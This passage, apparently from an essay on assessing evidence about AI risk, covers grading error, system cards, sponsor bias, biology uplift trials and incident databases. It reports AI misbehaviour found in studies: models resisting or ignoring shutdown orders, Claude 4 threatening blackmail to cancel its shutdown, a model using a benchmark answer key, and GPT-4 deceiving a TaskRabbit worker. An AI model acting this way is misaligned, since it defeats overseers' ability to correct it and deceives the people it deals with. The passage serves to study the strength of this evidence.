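Developers often have a second AI model grade the transcripts, and small grading errors matter a lot when the behaviour is rare. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain real misbehaviour, a grader that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest will flag 90 true cases and 297 false ones. The published rate would be 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate of 1%. If 5,000 transcripts contained misbehaviour, the same grader would give a rate of 46.5% instead of 50%, which is close enough for most purposes. The disobedience rates in the shutdown tests are low enough for errors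 like these to matter.

Selective reporting can look like good elicitation. Suppose testers try ten equally good prompts, and random error moves each score by about two points. The best of the ten will score about three points above the model's true average by luck. Trying ten prompts is still sensible, but the testers should measure the best prompt again on new questions.

Two reporting standards from 2025 make these faults easier to find. Under STREAM, which covers chemical and biological evaluations, developers should report how they elicited the model's abilities, how they scored its answers and how humans performed on the same test. Audit Cards describe the audit, including who the auditors were and what access they had. If any of these details is missing, an assessor has a reason to ask for it, though neither standard can fix a bad test.

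### System cards

A system card is hard to assess because the developer keeps much of the necessary information private. Only the developer knows everything in the training data, how many versions of the model and the test it tried, and which evaluations it left out. Outsiders can run a public benchmark on the released model, but they may not know whether it is the same version that the developer tested.

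The developer also chooses what to compare its system against. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* says that many safety arguments for AI claim a system is no worse than an existing one, even though nobody ever certified the existing one as safe. In a system card, the baseline is often the company's previous model. If five models in a row each misbehave two percentage points more often than the last, the company can call the increase small in every card, even though the total increase is ten points. An assessor should look for a fixed baseline, such as a limit the company set before testing.

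Outside testers can reduce some of this bias, depending on what the company let them see. Useful details include how long they had, whether they could switch off the safeguards, whether they saw the model's written reasoning, and whether the company could block publication. Limited access weakens a finding of safety much more than a finding of danger. Testers who find nothing in three days through the public interface may have missed a great deal, but any fault they document is still real.

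An assessor can try the checklist on the 9% figure for test awareness from the Claude Opus 4.7 card.

Elicitation pushes the 9% figure down, because it counts only what the model wrote, and a model could register that a task looks artificial without writing so. Construct validity may push the figure up, because a passing remark that something "could be a test" falls short of recognizing one. We also need to know how often the model makes such remarks in real use. If it did so in 8% of ordinary conversations, the 9% would be almost no evidence that it can tell tests from real use. Training data could also raise the figure, since a model that has read many discussions of AI testing may imitate them.

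The assessor needs to know who or what labelled the transcripts and how often careful readers agreed with the labels, because false alarms could account for much of a figure as low as 9%. If the testers dropped incomplete transcripts, the missing runs could also bias the figure. To check for selective reporting, the assessor needs to know why the figure comes from this evaluation and whether the others gave higher or lower ones. If the card doesn't include an answer to one of these questions, the assessor records "no information". A missing answer about the grader or the choice of evaluation should also count as a concern, because readers need both to interpret the figure.

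The risk of bias is therefore low for the claim that the model sometimes writes as though it were being tested, which a reader could confirm from a few transcripts. The risk is high for the claim that the model recognises tests 9% of the time, and the direction of the error is unclear. Higgins and colleagues advise assessors to leave the direction blank in such cases rather than guess.

### What funding does to results

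None of these checks accounts for who paid for the study. Medical researchers have measured how much the source of funding matters. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review led by Andreas Lundh, drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% interval | Quality of the evidence |
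|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 in every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would. The confidence interval for harms is too wide to show a difference. Conclusions also matched the results less often in sponsored studies, with a risk ratio of 0.83, so relying only on the abstract is riskier for those studies.

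The sponsored studies looked no worse on most standard checks, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who got which treatment. According to the review, the standard tools for assessing bias can't explain the industry's advantage.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. Using the same drugs matters because company-funded trials might report better results simply because companies test better drugs. Wyeth paid for fourteen trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in twelve of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the dataset, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own maker sponsored the trial.

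Most of this gap came from selective publication. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and adding the unpublished trials shrank the gap. Differences in patients, doses and trial length explained little of it, although Oostrom could not rule out unrecorded differences in design. The gap was also smaller after leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

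AI research has nothing as thorough, but it does have occasional comparisons of the same kind. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI had helped to fund. Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and measured about 10%. The gap shows how much a developer's choices can change a score without anyone reporting a false number. It is not a measure of dishonesty, because the two tests may have differed in the version of the model, the computing power per question and the set of problems.

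### Whether to mark down a conflicted study

Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, argues against giving every company-funded study a worse rating. Drug companies employ experienced people who follow documented procedures, and he saw little evidence that their trials were more often flawed or fraudulent. He thinks the problems come mainly from unpublished studies, selectively reported outcomes and the choice of what to compare a drug with. When a sponsor hides a trial, it biases the overall picture that a reviewer assembles from the published trials, so it is a mistake to treat that bias as a flaw in a sound trial from the same sponsor.

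How reviewers judge bias can change the verdict on a whole field. Hróbjartsson's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* contrasts two reviews of antidepressants. One rated all 131 of its trials at high risk of bias and called the evidence very low in quality. The other found no substantial link between funding and results, although it had few independent trials to compare, and for several drugs it rated the evidence behind most comparisons as moderate in quality.

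Oostrom's finding about publication mostly supports Sterne, but Sterne's solution, which is for reviewers to search trial registers and regulators' files for the missing studies, is harder to apply to AI. AI developers don't have to register an evaluation before they run it, so an assessor usually can't tell how many unfavourable results are missing. This is a good reason to lower the rating of a body of evidence that comes mostly from developers, even when each published test is sound.

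With TACIT, the tool that Hróbjartsson describes, the assessor looks separately at a trial's design, its conduct, and its analysis and reporting. A stage raises "notable concern" if somebody with an important conflict of interest had an important role in it. The assessor then examines that stage more closely, and the rating for bias depends on what they find. A system card would raise notable concern at every stage, because the developer designs the tests, runs them and writes them up. A university study that used free access from the same company would raise less concern if the company had no say in the design or the text.

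Groups and people other than companies can also have conflicts of interest. A safety organisation whose donors give because they fear a catastrophe could lose income if it finds little danger. Outside testers may lose their access if they embarrass a developer. A critic who has spent years calling the dangers hype has a reputation to protect. Researchers' personal ties matter in medicine too. In 195 drug trials that Hróbjartsson cites, the odds of a favourable result were 3.57 times as high when the lead investigators had financial ties to the manufacturer.

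Having a view is different from having a conflict of interest. Most researchers have a theory and hope for a particular result, which Hróbjartsson treats as a basic condition of doing research. A reasonable test for a conflict is whether the researcher would lose something definite, such as funding, access or standing, if the result went the other way. Without a limit like this, anyone assessing the power-seeking claim would have to discount almost everyone who has written about it.

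A conflict of interest can also make a finding more credible, if the finding goes against that interest. Sterne describes VIGOR, a trial sponsored by the drug company Merck to compare its painkiller Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen. Vioxx caused less damage to the gut, but patients taking it had five times the risk of a heart attack. Readers had good reason to trust that figure, because Merck had no reason to invent it. They also had good reason to doubt the published paper's suggestion that naproxen protected the heart, because all thirteen principal authors either worked for Merck or had financial ties to it. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart disease. By then, an estimated 80 million people had taken it.

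The same approach suits Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 had used an answer key, since the admission cast doubt on one of the company's own benchmark scores. That the model used the key deserves extra weight as evidence, while any explanation of why it did so needs the usual checks. But an assessor has to work out whether an admission actually harms the company. A developer that announces its model is dangerously good at hacking may also attract customers who want a capable model. Admitting that a safety test failed to catch a problem is much less likely to win customers.

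## Small experiments on whether AI helps people do harm

An unbiased study can still be inconclusive if too few people take part. Most experiments on whether AI helps people do harm have had 100 participants or fewer, and few participants complete the hardest tasks with or without AI.

### How an uplift study works

Researchers usually assign people at random to the groups in an uplift study, which are called arms. The uplift is the gap in results between the arm with AI and the baseline arm. It can be expressed as a ratio or a difference, and the choice can greatly change the impression a result gives. For example, a rise in success from 1% to 2% is a doubling, but an increase of only one percentage point. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as its main term because the label doesn't specify the design, the quantity estimated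 or the direction of the effect, all of which readers have to look up.

Many studies recruit novices, because a common fear is that AI will give them an expert's abilities. But people with some training may gain more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and they are more likely than novices to notice when a model is wrong.

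Anthropic uses the internet as its baseline because it is the easiest alternative to reach. Keeping AI out of that baseline now takes effort, since search engines answer questions with AI. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network. Four of the 76 people in the internet arm still reported using AI occasionally, but excluding these four participants did not change any of the conclusions.

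These experiments always use a stand-in task, because testing a real attack would be unethical. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials, left out buying supplies and setting up a laboratory, and let participants work on the tasks separately. An attacker would have to handle dangerous materials, complete the omitted steps, and combine the tasks into one project without getting caught.

These missing steps make it hard to convert uplift in a trial into added risk. Suppose an attack takes five independent steps and AI raises the chance of completing each one by a fifth. The chance of completing all five rises 2.5-fold (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5), though a trial of any single step could easily miss so small a change. But if a novice can't complete one of the steps even with AI, the chance stays at zero however much AI helps with the others. Respondents in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did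 Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

### The biology studies so far

Two studies from early 2024 set the pattern. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) gave written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and half of the 100 participants could use GPT-4. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams plan an attack on paper. Walsh (2024) argued that neither study was conclusive. The table's effect size for the RAND study comes second-hand, from a summary by the certification company AI CERTs.

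Anthropic has since published several trials in its system cards. The study with the most teams is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Study | Models | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | GPT-4 | 25 biologists and 25 students per arm | Written | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students; not significant |
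| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | Two models of 2023 | 15 teams of three | Written | 0.22 points lower with AI on a nine-point scale; p = 0.64 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 per arm | Written | Score of 63% ± 13% with AI, 25% ± 13% without |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | Leading models of mid-2025 | 77 with AI, 76 without | Laboratory | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
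| Zhang, February 2026 | Several, including o3 and Claude Opus 4 | 57 in all | On a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 12 with AI, 6 without | Written, by biologists with doctorates | 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18 with AI; significantly better than without |
| *A Threshold Exceedance Framework*, July 2026 | Reasoning models | 527 teams in three arms | Assessed by experts who did not know the arm | Below the danger threshold overall; biology of least concern |

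The number of participants can make a study look larger than it is. RAND's 45 participants worked in teams that each produced one plan, so the study had 15 results, spread over several conditions. The 527 teams in 2026 are a big improvement, but a finding of "below the threshold" still depends on where the researchers set the threshold.

Small groups can also make a newer model look worse than an older one. In the April 2026 card, biologists using Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6 critical errors on average, while an earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 made 5.6. The newer model may not have been worse, since each group had only ten people and the earlier one had four days to finish instead of three.

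### What a small trial can rule out

The power of a trial is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They call a result significant at the 5% level if a gap at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when AI makes no difference. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two arms, the number of people needed in each arm is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

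where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 5% to 10%, this gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per arm. The table applies the same formula to smaller trials. Its last column shows how high the true success rate in an arm could be even if nobody in that arm succeeded.

| People per arm | Chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% | Smallest rise from 5% with an 80% chance of detection | Upper limit if nobody succeeds |
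|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11% | to about 31% | 10% |
| 75 | 21% | to about 20% | 4% |
| 430 | 80% | to about 10% | 0.7% |

The formula is approximate and tends to overstate the power of the smallest trials. A trial with 30 people per arm can detect a sixfold rise but will nearly always miss a doubling.

Hong and colleagues chose 75 people per arm because they expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks, and a trial of that size has a 90% chance of detecting such a gap. The tasks were much harder than pilot tests had suggested, and only nine people completed them. The researchers calculated that, at the success rate they observed, their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit.

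"No significant difference" is therefore weak evidence against a modest uplift. Suppose a reader thinks AI is equally likely to double the success rate from 5% to 10% or to do nothing. With 75 people per arm, the trial will find no significant difference 95% of the time if AI does nothing, and about 79% of the time if AI doubles the success rate. That result should therefore raise the reader's probability of no effect from 50% to only 55%. If the alternative is instead the much larger rise that Hong and colleagues had planned for, the probability of no effect goes up to about 90%, because the trial would have missed a rise that large only a tenth of the time.

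The confidence interval is more useful than the verdict. For the ratio of success rates, it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes a doubling but not a tripling. In percentage points, the data are compatible with AI changing the success rate by anything from a decrease of about 10 points to an increase of about 7 (using Newcombe's method, a standard method for small counts). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. The trial is good evidence against a gap that large, at least for these novices using these models over eight weeks.

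In its report's abstract, RAND carefully concluded that existing models "did not measurably change the risk". The word "measurably" matters because a trial with 15 teams could miss a real change. To claim that AI gives no meaningful help, researchers should decide before the trial how much uplift would be tolerable, then check that the whole confidence interval falls below that amount.

Counting only complete successes also discards information. In the laboratory trial, 68.8% of the AI arm kept cells alive, against 55.3% of the internet arm (p = 0.059). The AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive.

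These results call for some caution because the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and because the 22 steps are not independent. Someone who gets far in a task has passed all the earlier steps. Still, the results are more consistent with AI giving modest help than with it giving none.

### Many tasks from a few people

Researchers can get more evidence from a small group by giving each person many tasks. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and helped to run the laboratory trial, had done this a year earlier in a trial of software developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen developers worked through 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer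 with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

Sixteen people were enough because the trial compared each developer's work with AI to the same developer's work without it. A fast developer is fast in both conditions, so differences in skill mostly cancel out. If the 16 people had been split into two groups, a couple of unusually fast developers in one group could have decided the result.

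Giving each developer more tasks can't make up for having few developers if the aim is to learn about developers in general, because AI may help some and slow others down. If its effect varies between developers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, even an unlimited number of tasks from 16 developers would leave a standard error of 20/√16 = 5 points, or a margin of error of about 10 points either way. That margin also covers only the kind of people in the sample. These were experienced developers working on large, familiar projects, so the result is weak evidence about beginners or unfamiliar code.

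The result also dated quickly, as the best estimate changed direction within a year. METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and described it in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers had declined to take part rather than work without AI, and others had held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. This reliance on AI also made the experiment harder to run.

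Biology trials can use only part of this design. Zhang had ten people without a scientific background answer many questions each, which works because answering one question teaches them little about the next. But someone who learns a laboratory technique with AI still knows it when they later have to work without AI. A laboratory trial therefore needs separate groups with and without AI, and many more people.

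### Written plans and laboratory work

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR. Four new leading models came out while it was running. Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions, so a version with 430 people per arm would need about 134,000 hours of laboratory time. A written trial takes days, so companies can fit one in before a release. But in July 2025, a table of seven AI companies in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one, Anthropic.

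Benchmarks aren't necessarily cheaper than trials. METR estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but once models score higher than experts, a high score no longer shows whether a novice could do the work with the model's help. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year to check how informative the quicker tests are. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants have been recruited.

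A written plan is a weak proxy for physical work, and grading one can overestimate or underestimate what a novice could do in practice. Writing a plan takes no manual skill, so a novice could write a good one and then fail at the bench. But a grader may fail a plan for a mistake that somebody in a laboratory would notice and correct on the second attempt. Anthropic itself calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios".

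The gap between Zhang's fourfold improvement on a computer and the null result in the laboratory seems to show that a lack of hands-on skill holds novices back. Some of Hong and colleagues' findings fit this reading. Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used the models more did no better at keeping cells alive. But 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so they may have got less help from the models than they could have.

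Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at one task in which people had to choose materials and a method before starting the hands-on work. Under the original coding, 56 people in the AI arm chose correctly, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could work, which raises the success rate to 41%. Many of those who failed would have done so however good their technique.

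Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of mid-2025 made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that the older models handled badly written questions much worse. This is a good reason to expect a larger uplift in a repeat of the trial, but the repeat is still needed, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, and nobody knows how many of the others would have succeeded with better advice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak defence. Their argument rests on expert judgment, drawn from about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, rather than on measurement.

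Researchers can use a shorter laboratory task, measuring progress at many points, as a middle option between assessing a written plan and running a costly trial of the whole process. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with ten people, recommends measuring progress this way over a single test of whether uplift occurred. Researchers watching the participants also saw why AI sometimes failed to help. The model invented details about the laboratory's equipment, which confused the people relying on it.

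### What "could not rule out" establishes

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections it uses for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic treated an uplift of 2.8 times or less as acceptable, and an uplift of 5 times, or a rise of 0.8 in the raw score, as a significant additional risk. The trial found an uplift of 2.53 times, which is below the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged it close enough that it was "unable to rule out ASL-3" and applied the safeguards.

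The statistics support that caution, because the 95% interval for the ratio includes 2.8 whether the ± figures are standard deviations or standard errors. If they are standard deviations in groups of nine, the interval runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.6. If they are standard errors, it runs from roughly 0.8 to 7.5.

The trial could not have reached the upper threshold, though. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score in the AI group would have been only 4 times as high, a rise of 75 percentage points. The trial could therefore clear the model or be inconclusive, but it could not show that the model was dangerous.

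"Could not rule out" describes a decision about safeguards, which Anthropic called "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). The decision means that Anthropic's tests did not show Opus 4 to be safe enough by the company's own standard, which can happen because the model is dangerous or because the tests are weak. An assessor should grade the trial result itself. That result is fairly good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but much weaker evidence that the model would have helped them carry one out, since every participant's plan contained critical failures.

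Findings of safety can rest on equally small experiments. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that most of Anthropic's case that this 2026 model could not replace the rarest weapons expertise depends on tests with people. For the earlier Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that the strongest single sign of danger at that level came from an exercise in which six teams used the model to work on a defence against a plant disease. Three teams included a plant disease specialist and three included a general microbiologist, and two of the generalist teams beat every specialist team. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

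If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance, so the result is compatible with Anthropic's reading. But six teams are too few to rule out a real advantage for specialists. Every team also had AI, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

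## Incident reports and single demonstrations

Six teams are too few to measure an average, but one case is enough to settle some claims. A single agent that ignored a genuine order to stop refutes the claim that agents never do so. The same case is almost no evidence of how often this happens, and it doesn't show why the agent carried on.

The details of a case can matter as much as the event. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how the model, posing as a blind person, misled a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit. The story spread widely as an example of an AI making a devious plan. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, point out that a researcher suggested using the site and browsed it for the model, which couldn't browse the web itself. The prompts are not public. The story is still evidence that GPT-4 could deceive someone, but it is much weaker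 evidence that the model would think of such a plan by itself.

### Finding the cause of a single case

Doctors often have to judge whether a drug caused one patient's reaction. Many use the WHO-UMC scale, from the World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala, Sweden. The table condenses the scale's criteria, as reproduced in *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)’s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization* (Puliyel and Naik, 2018). The last column applies them to an invented case in which files vanish from a company that uses an AI agent.

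| Category | Criteria for a drug reaction | The missing files |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Timing fits, nothing else explains the event, it responds to stopping the drug, it is a recognised kind of reaction, and it returns on a second dose if a test is necessary | Deletions stop when the company switches the agent off, and recur when engineers rerun the task on a copy |
| Probable | Timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the response to stopping the drug is reasonable | Deletions stop with the agent, and nobody else was logged in |
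| Possible | Timing fits, but something else could explain the event | An employee was editing the same folder |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, and another explanation is plausible | The files vanished a week after the agent's last session, during a disk fault |
| Conditional | More data are needed or under examination | Engineers are still reading the logs |
| Unassessable | Information is missing or contradictory, and nobody can supplement it | The logs no longer exist |

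According to *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, the guidance for raters is deliberately not explicit, so the category depends on the assessor's judgment. Researchers have also adapted the scale to non-drug treatments, as in *Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture*.

Giving a patient the drug again is called rechallenge, and the equivalent test is much easier with software. Engineers can restart an agent from a saved point as often as they like, changing one thing at a time. A model's output varies between runs, so one uneventful rerun proves little. But if the agent deleted the files in 30 of 100 reruns, and in none after the engineers removed one instruction, that would be strong evidence that the instruction contributed. Engineers need the full logs and the same model version to do this. Public databases mostly hold only high-level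 information, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, so outsiders can rarely learn much about the causes.

Some single reports are convincing even without a rechallenge or a telling sequence of events. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four kinds:

- the damaged tissue contains the drug, as when a urinary stone consists almost entirely of the drug triamterene;
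- the place or pattern of the injury points to the drug, as with mouth ulcers where someone applied aspirin;
- a physical test demonstrates the reaction, such as a skin test for an allergy that light sets off;
- the patient has an infection, and the organism matches one in the product.

An agent's log can be just as direct if it records the command that deleted the files. Aronson and Hauben also warn that a suspected cause may be an innocent bystander. A kidney stone containing only a little triamterene may have formed for other reasons, with the drug settling there later. Similarly, finding AI-written code on an attacker's computer doesn't show that the attack depended on AI.

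Even for these decisive cases, Aronson and Hauben say separate studies are needed to measure the size of the risk. Regulators haven't always waited for such studies. According to *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, case reports were part of the evidence for 71% of the withdrawals between 1953 and 2013.

### How incident databases collect cases

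Contributors to the AI Incident Database mostly submit news articles, and human editors pick out the distinct incidents. The database's definition of an incident covers alleged harms and near misses, so an entry doesn't mean anybody has confirmed the event.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a largely automated monitor of AI incidents, which it describes in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then classify each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. The OECD doesn't independently verify the reports. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate entry. A death that leads to a lawsuit can therefore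 be recorded as several incidents.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, plus 5,312 hazards. The two databases probably draw on much the same news, so a good part of the gap must come from how they collect reports and count incidents.

Most harms never reach either database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and pass it to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as relevant. If half of the remaining cases were lost at each of these six steps, the database would hold one harm in 64.

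The incidents that get reported are not typical. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds that press coverage favours large AI companies in English-speaking countries. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers incidents involving children, says that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event to report. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that news stories are also likely to miss technical incidents in which nobody dies. Cases where an agent keeps working after an order to stop will usually be of this kind.

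Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check incident counts based on press reports, because California requires companies that test them to report collisions within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never recorded more than four incidents. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, and allowing for late reporting raised it to at most 0.20. The database alone therefore gave almost no indication of when collisions were rising or falling.

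### Reports, users and rates

The number of reports depends on how many people use a system, how often it harms them and what share of the harms gets reported:

reports = users × harms per user × share reported

Suppose reports about a chatbot double in a year while its users triple.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 300 million |
| Reports | 500 | 1,000 |
| Reports per million users | 5 | 3.3 |
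| Harms per million users, if 10% get reported in both years | 50 | 33 |
| Harms per million users, if the share reported drops from 10% to 5% | 50 | 67 |

If incident reports about an AI product double while its number of users triples, reports per user fall by a third. But if journalists also become half as likely to cover each incident as the product becomes familiar, the true rate per user has risen by a third. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that public attention to AI inflates the counts in the AI Incident Database, while routine use makes each incident less newsworthy. When TIME wrote that reports of malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022, readers could not tell from that number how much of the rise came from wider use or greater attention.

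Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations in which Americans seek support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and tried to separate the rate of bad responses from the amount of use. They estimated that chatbots encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of such conversations grew from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%. That fall comes entirely from OpenAI's own figures for how often its models respond well, which the researchers applied to every company's chatbots. After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, they found a 59% probability that use grew while the rate of bad responses fell.

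The incident databases would not have been a substitute. An automated count of matching harms in the AI Incident Database jumped from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all the increase came from two entries that summarised wider problems, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about its users.

### When nothing has gone wrong

An empty database is poor evidence that a harm doesn't happen, because nobody knows how many chances it had to happen or how many cases went unnoticed. A test with a known number of trials is more informative. If an event has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

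(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, an agent that handled a million tasks a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

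The trials have to be independent. Running ten tasks a hundred times each gives 1,000 results, but if success depends mostly on the task, they provide little more evidence than ten results would. The testers also have to notice the failures. If they catch only one in ten, the upper limit on the failure rate after 1,000 trials with no observed failures rises from 0.3% to 3%.

A clean record also applies only to the conditions tested. In the shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 had a clean record on one set of tasks until the researchers removed the signature check.

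### Grading the shutdown claim

The tests by Biyani and colleagues followed a study by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad examines in detail. Schlatter's team gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would lead to a shutdown. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

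These high figures are weak support for the shutdown claim, because the claim requires a clear instruction to stop. The models had a task to finish and only a warning that something would interrupt it. When the researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instructions made explicit that the shutdown came before the task, and it fell to 2% only when they told the model to put the shutdown above everything else.

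A team at Google DeepMind then repeated the experiment with three leading models and explained what compliance involved, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation.

The evidence for the shutdown claim is still strong. Confusion may explain much of what Schlatter's team saw, but in the later tests the models could verify the request, and they sometimes carried on anyway. An assessor should lower the grade only if the transcripts showed that the requests were unclear or that the graders had mislabelled the responses.

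The evidence is much weaker on how often agents disobey in ordinary use and on whether they do so to survive. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions "to avoid being shut down". That wording combines a well-supported claim, that the systems violated instructions, with a poorly supported one about their motive.

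Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment looks like better evidence of motive. Claude 4, working with invented company emails, threatened to expose a supervisor's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. Because the threat was aimed at the shutdown itself, a wish to finish some routine task is a less obvious explanation. The more the scenario steered the model toward making the threat, the weaker this evidence is.

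### The comparison with ape-language research

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think that research on scheming is repeating the mistakes of researchers who taught sign language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. Those researchers reported remarkable results. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that Nim's longest sequence was sixteen signs begging for an orange, with little or no grammar, and that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

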